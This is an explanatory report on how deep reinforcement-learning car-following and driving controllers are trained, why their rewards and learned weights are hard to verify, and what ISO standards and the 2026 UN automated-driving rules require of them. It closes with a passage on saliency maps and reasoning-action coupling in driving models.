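# Verifying and certifying deep reinforcement-learning controllers for automated vehicles

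## What a deep reinforcement-learning controller is and what certifying it means

Automated vehicles do part or all of the driving for a person. The controller is the software that decides, many times a second, how hard to accelerate, brake or steer. Engineers traditionally wrote controllers by hand, as equations and rules. A deep reinforcement-learning controller is instead a neural network trained in a simulator. The network tries out actions, a formula scores the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to raise its score. Research groups have trained such networks to follow the car ahead and to change lanes, and several companies now use the same kind of training for vehicles on public roads.

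Before a vehicle goes on sale or carries passengers, someone has to decide whether it meets the safety rules. In some countries an authority decides before sale, which is called type approval, while in others the manufacturer decides and is legally responsible for the decision. Both approaches require evidence, and this evidence is hard to produce for a trained network. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call the lack of rigorous guarantees about behaviour a major barrier to deployment.

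### How the controller learns

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning (RL) task as a Markov decision process, which consists of sets of states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a reward (a number for each state and action) and a discount factor γ, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a function from what the vehicle observes to an action. Training searches for a policy with a high expected discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The learning is "deep" when the policy is a neural network. The policy and its surroundings form a closed loop because each action changes what the vehicle observes next.

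Car following is about the smallest driving task that contains all of these parts. The policy receives the gap to the car ahead, the car's own speed and the speed of the car ahead, and returns an acceleration. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained almost exactly this controller in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*. Their network receives the difference between the two speeds instead of the leader's speed, which gives it the same information. It has one hidden layer of 30 units, and its output is always between −3 and 3 m/s².

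Training used 1,341 stretches of car following from recordings of a Californian freeway. The recordings supply the starting positions and the movement of the lead car. Every tenth of a second, the simulator applies the policy's acceleration to the following car, which it treats as a moving point, and calculates the new speed and gap.

The training algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient, trains two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much discounted reward will follow from a given action in a given state. At each step the algorithm adds random noise to the actor's acceleration, so that training also covers actions the actor would not have produced. It stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state in a memory. It then draws 32 stored steps at random and adjusts the critic so that its estimate for each step comes closer to the reward received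 plus γ times its estimate for the following step. Finally, it adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimates for the actor's actions. When training ends, the actor alone is the controller, and nobody has written a rule for when it should brake.

### The reward is a preference

What the designers do write is the reward. For their car-following policy Zhu and colleagues added up three terms with equal weight:

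r = F(time to collision) + F(headway) − F(jerk)

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed. Its term is log(TTC/7) when TTC is below seven seconds and zero otherwise, so it falls towards minus infinity as a crash approaches. Headway is the time between the lead car and the following car passing the same point. Its term peaks at about 0.65 for a headway near 1.3 seconds and drops towards zero for much shorter or longer ones. Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, and its term grows from 0 to 1 with the square of the jerk.

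This reward is sensible but far from a safety rule. For a car with 3.5 seconds to collision and a headway of 1.3 seconds, the safety term (with a natural logarithm) is −0.69 and the headway term is +0.65, so the danger and the good spacing almost cancel. If a car drives two metres behind its leader and both are travelling at 30 m/s, the closing speed is zero, so the safety term is also zero. The car loses only the headway score, at most 0.65 per step, although it would have no room to stop if the leader braked hard. No choice of weights could make this policy brake harder than 3 m/s², although a car on a dry road can manage about 9 m/s².

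Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021), in *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, allowed the full 9 m/s² and used a different safety term, which compares the braking needed to avoid a collision with comfortable braking. They capped the penalty at −1 per step because the cap made learning more stable. Ideal gap-keeping earns 0.5 per step, so one tenth of a second at the worst penalty cancels the reward from two tenths of a second of ideal following. Their discount factor of 0.95 per step also shrinks a penalty five seconds ahead to about a thirteenth of its size. *Modified DDPG car-following model with a real-world human driving experience* (2021) reuses this reward and gives the weights as 1.0 for safety, 0.5 for the gap and 0.004 for jerk. Safety has the largest weight, but enough reward from the other terms can still outweigh it.

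A harsher penalty would move the balance without changing the kind of statement the designer is making. Training raises the average score over the situations that the simulator happened to produce, and situations it never produced do not enter the average. The results fit this. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, 8% of the policy's minimum times to collision were below five seconds, against 35% for the human drivers in the recordings. That is a clear improvement and some way short of "never". Hart and colleagues saw no crash at all with a wide range of artificial and recorded lead cars, full braking included, which is a stronger result but still one about the runs they simulated. (Rewards can also be plainly wrong, so that a policy scores well by driving badly; the examples here are well chosen and give no guarantee either.)

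### Rules, imitation and trial and error

*Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) illustrates how a learned policy differs from hand-written code. Its reward uses a desired speed, calculated by subtracting a standstill distance from the gap and dividing the result by the desired time gap. If a programmer put that formula directly into a cruise controller, the controller would command that speed every time, and anyone could read the formula and work out its consequences. In the paper, the formula is part of the reward instead. The policy loses points in proportion to the square of its deviation from the desired speed, down to a fixed floor, and what it does in any particular case depends on how training went.

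A second alternative is imitation learning, which needs no reward because the network learns to reproduce the acceleration a human driver chose in each recorded situation. Zhu and colleagues object that people may not drive optimally, and that passengers may not want a car that drives as they do. Wang (2026) adds in *DriveZero* that the quality and variety of the recordings limit what a network can learn. RL removes this limit but depends on the reward and the simulator.

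In practice, developers mix the methods. Zhu and colleagues fitted their headway term to human driving data. DriveZero turns driving logs into interactive simulations, uses RL to train a "teacher" policy in them, and then trains a camera-only network to copy the teacher. The teacher, helped by a search over possible actions, scored better than the recorded human driving on the nuPlan planning benchmark, though the results so far are only from benchmarks.

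### Where vehicles use it today

How much must be proved about an RL controller depends a good deal on where it sits in the driving software. The lowest level contains the control loops that turn a demanded acceleration into throttle and brake pressure. The car-following policy sits one level up and assumes such a loop exists. In the simulator of Zhu and colleagues, the car takes on the commanded acceleration at once, which a real car does not. The next level makes tactical choices, such as whether to change lane. *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* uses one policy for both of these upper levels, selecting a manoeuvre and an acceleration together. All of these car-following and lane-change policies are research.

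In the public-road deployments that companies describe, RL is used at the top of the stack, as a further training stage for large driving models. Waymo's robotaxis run with nobody at the wheel, using an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. Those conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, are called the operational design domain. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes RL in simulation as part of this system's training, in which a separate model, the Critic, gives feedback on the driving. By August 2026, the fleet had passed 200 million driverless miles, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). A separate onboard layer checks every trajectory the trained model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and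 can block it.

Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, and the driver must watch the road throughout. The release notes for version 14.3.4, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), list an upgraded RL stage, more training on hard examples and added rewards for "better proactive safety" around small animals. According to the notes, FSD now shares one model with Tesla's Robotaxi service. Tesla says that service has driven one million miles without supervision, but the company has not said whether the figure includes test drives, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

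The Chinese supplier Momenta (2026) announced in April that its R7 model, trained by RL in a learned traffic simulation, had entered mass production. More than 800,000 vehicles carry a Momenta system, but it is unclear how many run an RL-trained model. Nvidia is at an earlier stage. It has released Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model with 32 billion parameters, and an open RL training environment, according to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*. The ride-hailing company Bolt has picked the Alpamayo software for at least 25,000 robotaxis in Europe, but that project starts with data collection in Madrid in 2027, according to Lambert (2026) in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*.

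These are mostly the companies' own accounts, and those from Waymo, Tesla and Momenta do not give the reward functions. They do establish that RL now shapes how cars behave in ordinary traffic, but an outsider cannot tell how much of that behaviour comes from RL and how much from the other training stages.

### Verification, validation and certification

The car-following policy helps to distinguish these three words, which people often use interchangeably. Verification means determining whether a system meets its specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough for a machine to check. For example, a specification might require that the commanded acceleration is never above zero when the gap is below ten metres and the lead car is slower. Tests can show that the policy breaks this rule, but not that it never does, because gap and speed vary continuously and no set of tests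 contains every combination. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that the policy follows the rule for all combinations, within a model of the system.

Validation means checking whether the specification and the model suit the real road. A policy could satisfy the ten-metre rule in every case and still hit the car in front because the road was icy or the radar overestimated the gap.

Certification is a decision by an authority or the responsible manufacturer that a vehicle meets the rules. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW made such a decision in April 2026, when it granted FSD Supervised a type approval with provisional validity in the Netherlands. It had examined the system for more than a year and a half on a test track and public roads. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) reports 1.6 million kilometres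 of European road data and over 400 individual requirements. RDW approved the software as a driver assistance system, for which the driver remains responsible, and did not find that it can drive alone.

The later history of this approval shows how much of certification depends on matters that no proof about a neural network would settle. By 3 November, ten European countries allowed the system, while an EU-wide vote was still pending. According to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026), before Germany would support approval across Europe, it wanted Tesla to reduce how far above the speed limit drivers could set the car to go and to stop using the name "Full Self-Driving". Tesla agreed to both.

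These terms are not always used this way in the literature. Marzari and colleagues use "certify" to mean proving a property of a policy, which is verification. Waymo calls its onboard trajectory check a validation layer, but "safety filter" is the clearer name because the check runs while the car is driving and can block an action.

A policy is interpretable if a person can follow how it arrives at an action, and verifiable if a tool can prove or refute a stated property of it in reasonable time. A policy can be verifiable without being interpretable. The network of Zhu and colleagues has about 150 weights, and nobody could read a braking rule off them. A solver can still prove or refute properties of the network because each of its 30 hidden units is either active or inactive for a given input. That leaves at most about a billion combinations, and the solver can rule out most of them in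 large blocks. Verification gets harder as networks grow, since the worst-case effort increases exponentially with the number of such units, and a model with 32 billion parameters is some 200 million times larger than this one.

The main obstacle to certifying these controllers is evidence. Performance can be measured, though imperfectly. Tesla reports one major collision per 6.0 million miles with FSD engaged, about a ninth of the rate for the average American driver (one per 660,000 miles) and about a third of the rate for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) points out that nobody independent has audited these figures. Even perfect figures would describe only past driving by the software in use at the time, and version 15, which Tesla began to release in November 2026, changes every part of the driving network. An approval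 has to cover situations that have not yet occurred. Marzari and colleagues hold that empirical validation alone cannot rule out rare failures in such situations. Proofs could, but while they are feasible for a 30-unit car-following policy, they are far from feasible for the models now on the road.

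## What safety standards and vehicle approval rules require

The evidence for an automated vehicle has to satisfy engineering standards and legal rules. The standards, mostly from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describe how to develop a safe vehicle. They are voluntary, but manufacturers follow them to show that their work meets the state of the art. The legal rules set the conditions for putting the vehicle on the road. Neither forbids a learned controller, but the older standards were written for software that people design step by step, and training a network skips most of those steps.

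### From hazard to test: ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the standard for functional safety in road vehicles, meaning protection against hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. Developers who follow it must document the links from each hazard to a safety goal, requirements, design, code and tests, and be able to trace those links in both directions.

For the car-following controller, an obvious hazard is that the car fails to slow down while the gap is closing. Engineers rate a hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation occurs and how easily someone could still prevent harm. Together, these ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (least strict) to D. On a motorway, injury and frequency both get the highest rating. If an attentive driver can usually step in, the level is B or C, but with nobody at the wheel it is D. The same network must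 therefore meet stricter requirements in a robotaxi than in a cruise control. Engineers can rate hazards this way for a learned policy as for any other software, because the ratings concern the car's behaviour.

Engineers derive the safety goal from the hazard, so here the car must not brake so little or so late that it hits the vehicle ahead. They then turn the goal into numerical requirements, which training a policy does not produce. Suppose two cars drive at 30 m/s with a gap of 39 metres, close to the spacing that Zhu and colleagues' reward favours, and the leader brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s². The leader stops within 75 metres. The policy cannot brake harder than 3 m/s², so its car needs 150 metres and hits the leader at about 15 m/s even if it brakes immediately. Engineers could find this problem before running a simulation by checking the policy against a written requirement for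 minimum braking. They could then widen the range of the policy's output, lengthen the gap or add a separate emergency brake. The reward contains no minimum-braking requirement, so somebody has to write one independently.

At the design stage, the developer of a hand-written controller can point to the part that meets each requirement, such as a function that calculates the minimum safe gap. The network has no such part. Its roughly 150 weights act together, and changing one of them can alter the braking in many situations at once. What the developer can document is the structure of the network, its inputs and outputs, the reward, the simulator, the training settings and the reason for choosing the final set of weights. This explains where the policy came from without showing that it meets the requirement. (ISO 26262 also lets developers split an integrity level between independent components,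 so that the network carries less of the burden.)

Reviewing the code that runs a neural network is easy but reveals little about how the controller will behave, because the weights determine its behaviour. The code multiplies, adds and applies a simple threshold, and a reviewer can check it in an afternoon. The nearest equivalent to the weights in ISO 26262 is calibration data, the numbers engineers use to tune a finished program. Developers must specify such data, with permitted ranges, and verify it, but nobody can say what the correct value of a single weight would be.

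The tests at the end of the chain are also much less informative for a learned policy. ISO 26262 recommends measuring how much of the program the tests have exercised, for instance whether they have taken every branch in the code. If each of the 30 hidden units is treated as a branch, full coverage means that every unit has been active in some test and inactive in another. A handful of inputs can achieve that, although there are up to a billion combinations of active and inactive units. A learned policy therefore needs either a measure of completeness based on traffic situations or a proof that holds for all inputs. Such a proof would fit into the chain because ISO 26262 already lists formal verification among its methods.

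### Hazards without a fault: ISO 21448

A policy can brake too late and cause a crash without any malfunction, even when its weights are exactly those that training produced and the processor evaluates them correctly. ISO 21448 (2022) addresses this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality". The standard covers gaps in the specification, performance limits of sensors and algorithms, and foreseeable misuse.

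Its central idea is the triggering condition, a circumstance in which such a weakness leads to dangerous behaviour. The car-following reward has such a weakness because its safety term does not penalise a car for driving two metres behind its leader at the same speed. The triggering condition is hard braking by the leader. An engineer can find this particular weakness by reading the reward formula.

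Other weaknesses may exist only in the learned weights. For example, the policy may accelerate for no apparent reason at a narrow combination of gap and speeds that nobody would think to test. ISO 21448 requires developers to address the hazardous scenarios they know and search for those they don't, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a learned policy, that means providing a list of known triggering conditions, the results of a systematic search for more, and a reason to believe that the search went far enough. The last is the hardest to provide because the weights don't suggest where to look, as the structure of hand-written code does.

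### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both standards to components that use AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. Developers who apply it derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, choose measures against wrong outputs, build an argument that the component meets its requirements, and monitor it in operation. They must also manage the data as rigorously as the software, from specification to verification.

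That fits a network trained on a fixed set of labelled images better than it fits deep RL, because an RL policy generates most of its own training data. When Zhu and colleagues trained their policy, its actions determined the gaps and speeds that followed each recorded starting position. Evidence about the data would therefore have to cover the simulator, the starting situations and the reward, and include a record of the states the policy visited. It would also have to show that those states match the operational design domain, since recordings from a Californian freeway are weak evidence for an icy road in Finland.

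### The UN rules of June 2026

Governments agree on international vehicle rules in the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, which contain the same technical requirements for automated driving systems under two treaties. Neither covers driver assistance, so they apply to a car-following policy only when it is part of a larger automated system, which the authority judges as a whole.

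According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the technical regulation took about ten years to finalise and does not prescribe a single performance figure. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and in-service monitoring.

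The safety management system is the set of responsibilities and procedures a company uses to control risk. It has to cover the whole life of the automated driving system, and auditors check it. According to a summary of draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes UN vehicle documents, the authority verifies, among other things, that the safety policy sets out principles, organisational structure and evidence of commitment to safety. The guidance also covers the qualifications of the people who make safety decisions. For a trained control policy, an auditor would presumably want to know who may change the reward, how the company tracks simulator versions and what a retrained network must pass before release.

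The safety case is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of claims, evidence, and arguments connecting them. For car following, the main claim might be that the vehicle never runs into the car ahead in a situation that a competent driver could have handled. The argument could divide this into smaller claims: the sensors measure gap and speed to within a stated error, the policy commands enough braking for every gap and speed the sensors can report, and the brakes deliver what the policy commands. Measurements support the claims about sensors and brakes fairly well. No number of simulated drives can establish the claim about the policy, because it covers every gap and speed the sensors can report. The developer can prove that claim, replace it with a weaker statistical one, or have another component guarantee enough braking.

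Evidence must come from virtual, track and real-world testing, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports. This matters particularly for deep RL because a policy adapts to the simulator in which it trains, including the simulator's mistakes. If Zhu and colleagues tested their policy only in the simulator that trained it, where the brakes respond instantly, its braking would look better than it would be in a real car. Track measurements of how fast the real brakes respond would reveal the simulator's error.

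After a vehicle goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor its performance and report significant safety events, and the vehicle must record safety-relevant data. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has tested possible indicators for this monitoring on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American driving study. For telling crashes from normal driving, the distance to the car ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A car-following policy already calculates or receives both, so the manufacturer could log them with almost no extra work. The result also suggests that reward designers should be a little cautious about relying on time to collision alone, as Zhu and colleagues do in their safety term.

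### The competent and careful driver

The regulation sets a general benchmark that the system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in the British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). The department points out that this is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Tesla's comparison of its crash rate with that of the average American driver would therefore not be enough, and neither would Zhu and colleagues' comparison of their policy with unselected freeway drivers.

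Manufacturers can largely decide how to make the benchmark measurable. Under the proposed wording in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they should explain how they define and apply it, may combine several approaches, and need not treat any one approach as the best. Examples include comparison with a reference driver and with a set of expected behaviours.

An older rule, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, shows how a reference driver works. Its model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². In the example with the 39-metre gap, this driver stops roughly ten metres short of the leader, while the car-following policy crashes even though it has no reaction time. A reference driver thus turns a vague phrase into a test that a policy can clearly fail, but only for situations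 that somebody has modelled.

Expected behaviours are easier for the public to understand but harder to compute. In workshops commissioned by the Department for Transport, participants readily described careful driving in terms of behaviour, and much less in terms of statistics, though they found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. In an earlier British consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one. The department has nevertheless proposed the standard for Britain's authorisation scheme, partly to stay in line with the UN rules. It also notes that industry respondents saw no defined or measurable higher standard.

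### Which rules bind whom, and when

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 vehicle agreement on 30 July 2026, which opened a six-month period for objections. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object in that time, the regulation is adopted and enters into force on the day of adoption. There are 62 parties, according to an AFP report in The Korea Herald, so 13 objections would block it. This is unlikely, because more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and all of those agreed. The secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles told AFP that he expects entry into force in January 2027. In June, UN News gave a timeline of "roughly one month", which the formal notice contradicts. A country that objects, or declares that it does not intend to apply the regulation, is not bound by it.

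The technical regulation, by contrast, is a template with no direct legal force, and each country decides through its own procedure how much of it to adopt. Twelve parties to the 1998 agreement, including the United States, China, the EU and Japan, established it by consensus on 24 June 2026, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026).

A guidance document is meant to help authorities apply both texts in the same way. It adds no obligations, but it covers matters that would be important in practice, such as the structure of a safety case and the credibility of simulation. The working party sent it to the WP.29 session of 16–20 November 2026 as an informal paper. WP.29 is due to consider it as an official document, and possibly adopt it, in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*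 (2026). The first approvals under Regulation No. 185 could therefore come before the guidance is final. Work on amendments has also begun, and final drafts are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The EU, Japan and South Korea use type approval, and countries that apply the same UN regulation recognise each other's approvals under it. The EU also has its own approval rule for fully automated vehicles, which combines performance tests with documentation from the manufacturer and a safety management system. Britain plans to add a second stage after type approval, in which the government would decide whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally on British roads.

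In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. No one approves the vehicles before sale, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order a recall afterwards. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force as of May 2026. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that accepts a technical regulation is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of it, and must give written reasons if it cannot. In July NHTSA also began updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and verification, and it will take comments until July 2027. For now, an American developer of an RL-trained driver must first convince its own management that the system is safe, and may have to convince investigators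 or a court if something later goes wrong.

China belongs to the 1998 agreement and is preparing a national regulation. Its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that this regulation builds on the draft technical regulation and adds more detailed provisions. A manufacturer that sells in all three markets may therefore be able to reuse much of one safety case, but it will have to convince different people in each.

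### What the UN texts contain about AI

WP.29 adopted a guidance document on AI (WP.29/1182) in June 2024. According to UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), it contains definitions, a list of uses in vehicles and a few recommendations. It recommends that developers consider safety, security, environmental performance and effects on society, validate AI systems before deployment, and comply with data protection law. It also recommends that updates from AI functions not significantly change certified functions unless certification resumes. None of the recommendations concerns reinforcement learning or explainability.

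The recommendation on updates would have the greatest effect on deep RL. It practically rules out a policy that keeps learning in customers' cars. A developer can retrain the policy in-house, but even a small correction for one situation may change how the car brakes in others, so evidence about the old weights does not automatically apply to the new ones.

The proposal for GTR No. 26 also included a statement on the use of AI. In December 2025, the supplier and carmaker associations CLEPA and OICA proposed clarifying it in *ADS* (2025). The statement does not seem to have created separate requirements for learned driving, because in October 2026 Japan was still proposing to examine whether "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model performs the entire driving task, need requirements of their own.

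A separate UN working group is compiling a reference document on AI in vehicle safety systems. Its drafts define AI-based systems as "connectionist" systems trained with machine learning, which covers any policy network, however it was trained. An April 2026 version of the group's risk catalogue lists 23 risks, including black-box behaviour, insufficient test coverage and training data that doesn't match road conditions, GlobalAutoRegs reports. For each risk, the catalogue cites ways to manage it from ISO/PAS 8800 and other documents. According to GlobalAutoRegs, these are illustrations for manufacturers and authorities with no legal force, and the formal version is not due until June 2027.

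Aviation has more detailed rules for machine learning but has been just as slow to cover reinforcement learning. The 2024 edition of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning to a later edition. ARP6983/ED-324, the joint standard that SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting, initially covered only supervised models that do not change after training. An engineer with an RL-trained car-following policy could use the methods in these documents for managing data and requirements, but would find little on rewards or on policies that generate their own training data.

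### Whether the rules demand interpretability

None of these rules requires manufacturers to use a policy that a person can read. Regulation No. 185 requires a convincing safety case, and a proof or a well-designed test campaign can support one even if nobody can explain the weights. The EU's AI Act requires transparency from high-risk AI systems, but it leaves vehicles under type approval mostly to the vehicle rules. Its requirements would apply to these vehicles only through future changes to those rules. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, advises governments in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that AI systems should be able to explain how particular inputs led to particular decisions. Governments have not yet made this a condition of approval at UN level.

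It is less certain whether assessors can do their work without interpretability. When Britain and Germany proposed the working group on AI in March 2025, they argued that authorities and their technical services "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI, according to UNECE's *AI* (2025). A year later, Sweden's representative still saw a need to clarify how these bodies should assess AI. But the carmakers' association OICA has maintained that the existing UN rules also work for machine learning as currently used in vehicles, and Canada has said it prefers rules that do not depend on the technology, as GlobalAutoRegs records.

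Japan's more specific concerns about end-to-end systems are that assessors can see little of how the system decides, may be unable to reproduce its behaviour, and have trouble finding the cause of an accident. Reproducing a decision takes frozen weights and a complete record of the inputs, but not a readable policy. This is trivial for a car-following policy with three inputs, while a large driving model that works from camera images needs far more storage and careful control of the software and hardware.

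A readable policy would help most in accident investigation. After a crash, investigators could feed the recorded gap and speeds into the car-following network and establish that it had commanded 1 m/s² of braking when 3 m/s² was available. They could not point to a mistaken rule, because the network has no explicit rules. The manufacturer could add similar situations to the training and show that the new network brakes harder in the situation that led to the crash. It would still have to explain to the authority why the old network had failed there and how it knows that the same weakness does not exist in other situations.

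## Why a trained policy is hard to inspect, and whether readable policies help

It is hard to get from the car-following network's roughly 150 weights to a statement about how the car drives, even though anyone who has them can work out the commanded acceleration with a pocket calculator. Each of the 30 hidden units multiplies each of the three inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network then takes a weighted sum of the 30 results and limits it to the permitted range.

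While the same units stay active, the acceleration (before the limit) is a linear formula in the three inputs. When the gap or a speed changes enough to switch a unit on or off, a different formula applies. Thirty such switching boundaries divide the three-dimensional input space into at most 4,526 regions, so the network is equivalent to a list of up to 4,526 formulas, each with its own region. Even for a network this small, nobody can keep such a list in mind.

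### Where the opacity comes from

The list shows why no weight corresponds to a single requirement. The requirement to brake hard enough when the gap is closing applies to every formula for short gaps and high closing speeds. Each formula is a sum over the active units, and each of those units is also active in many other regions, perhaps including long gaps at steady speed.

Regions are also a better measure of test coverage than the units that code coverage would count. Counting regions is practical with three inputs, but a network with the same 30 units and twelve inputs can have up to 194 million regions.

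*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) repeats a warning by Salay and colleagues that separate training runs on the same data can give different results. RL adds more randomness through the noise and random draws used in training. A developer can reproduce a network exactly by fixing the random numbers. But retraining after adding a single braking scenario or slightly changing the reward produces different weights throughout the network, and the developer has to build up at least part of the driving record again.

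Someone who could read all the formulas would still have to work out how the car behaves over a whole drive. Suppose the policy brakes 0.1 m/s² less than it should, an error too small to notice in a single decision. If the error persists for ten seconds, the car is 1 m/s faster and five metres closer to its leader than intended. The policy receives the shorter gap as input and would normally correct for it, but the correction depends on formulas for situations that rarely arise in good driving and that training may have barely covered. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust to small disturbances at every step and still become unsafe over a long drive because errors compound.

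### Errors in the reward

People wrote the reward, and it is much shorter than the network, so it seems the natural place to look up what the policy is supposed to do. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in 19 publications on RL for driving, ten of them in detail and mostly with help from the original researchers, and found faults in nearly all of them.

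At least 13 of the 19 rewarded a way of driving as well as its results, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the lane centre or not changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The headway term of Zhu and colleagues has the same weakness, since it gives its highest score to a headway of about 1.3 seconds on both dry asphalt and ice.

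Knox and colleagues then compared two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it never leaves its parking space. Anyone would prefer the second, but seven of the nine rewards for which they could calculate both totals gave more points to the crash. The car-following reward also fails this test. A car that follows ideally for one minute earns about 0.65 points in each of 600 steps, or 390 in all. If it then closes in on its leader at a constant speed until they collide, the safety term deducts only about 67 points over the last seven seconds, and the formula contains no separate penalty for the impact. A parked car earns roughly nothing. (Like those of Knox and colleagues, this calculation leaves out discounting.)

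The remaining two rewards scored the parked car higher, so the question was how often a policy could crash and still score as well as staying parked. Suppose a completed trip earns one point, a crash loses ten and staying parked earns zero. A policy that completes ten trips for every crash then scores the same as not driving, and any safer policy scores better. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver and still score at least as well as not driving. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply, and all are research rewards from 2021 or earlier.

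Such leniency has a practical purpose, since a policy that still crashes constantly may learn not to move at all if crashes carry a realistic penalty. Hart and colleagues capped their penalty for a similar reason. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

All eight research teams that described how they designed their reward had adjusted it by trial and error until the trained policy drove satisfactorily. Good results under the conditions used for that tuning are therefore partly a product of selection, and are weaker evidence of how the policy would drive under other conditions. An assessor would also need a complete description of the training task, but only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run.

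### Explaining single decisions

Explanation methods mostly leave the network unchanged and add something people can read. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe several kinds used in driving. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. A counterfactual explanation shows how the output would change if the input were slightly different. A language explanation gives a reason in words, for example that the car is slowing for a pedestrian.

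The car-following policy takes no image as input, so its saliency map is just three numbers, which give the change in acceleration per metre of gap and per unit of each speed input. These numbers are exact because they are the coefficients of the formula for the current region. They may be quite different in the next region, where the policy might even brake less as the gap shrinks. Counterfactuals have the same limit. An investigator can run the network with a gap of 34 metres instead of 39 and learn exactly what it does at 34 metres, but not what it does at 33. Explaining one decision therefore doesn't prove anything about the next, and a safety requirement has to hold for all of them.

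When the input is an image, it is also unclear what a saliency map means. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested this on the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Trained networks are known for opening a tunnel through the wall to reach the bricks at the top. A common way to make a saliency map is to blur a small patch of the image and measure how much the network's output changes. Such a map highlights the tunnel, which suggests the network has learned to aim at tunnels.

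If that were true, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it moves. The researchers tested this in a version of the game that let them rearrange the objects. When they shifted the bricks sideways and mirrored the scene, the highlighting did not follow the tunnel. The map had shown that certain pixels mattered in one picture, and the observers had inferred the aiming at tunnels themselves.

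This kind of check was rare. In 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about trained policies, only three of which had further experimental support. They recommend treating the maps as a source of hypotheses. Their experiments used Atari games, so they do not show how often saliency maps mislead engineers who work on cars. But the same check is easy to apply in a driving simulator, where a tester can move a pedestrian to the other side of the street and see whether the highlighting moves too.

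Large driving models now commonly write out their reasoning before they produce a trajectory. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the trajectory depends on this text in four models, including two from the Alpamayo family. The researchers changed the meaning of each model's reasoning, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and had the model continue from the altered text. Because any new wording can shift the output a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For scale, they also measured the effect of blanking the cameras.

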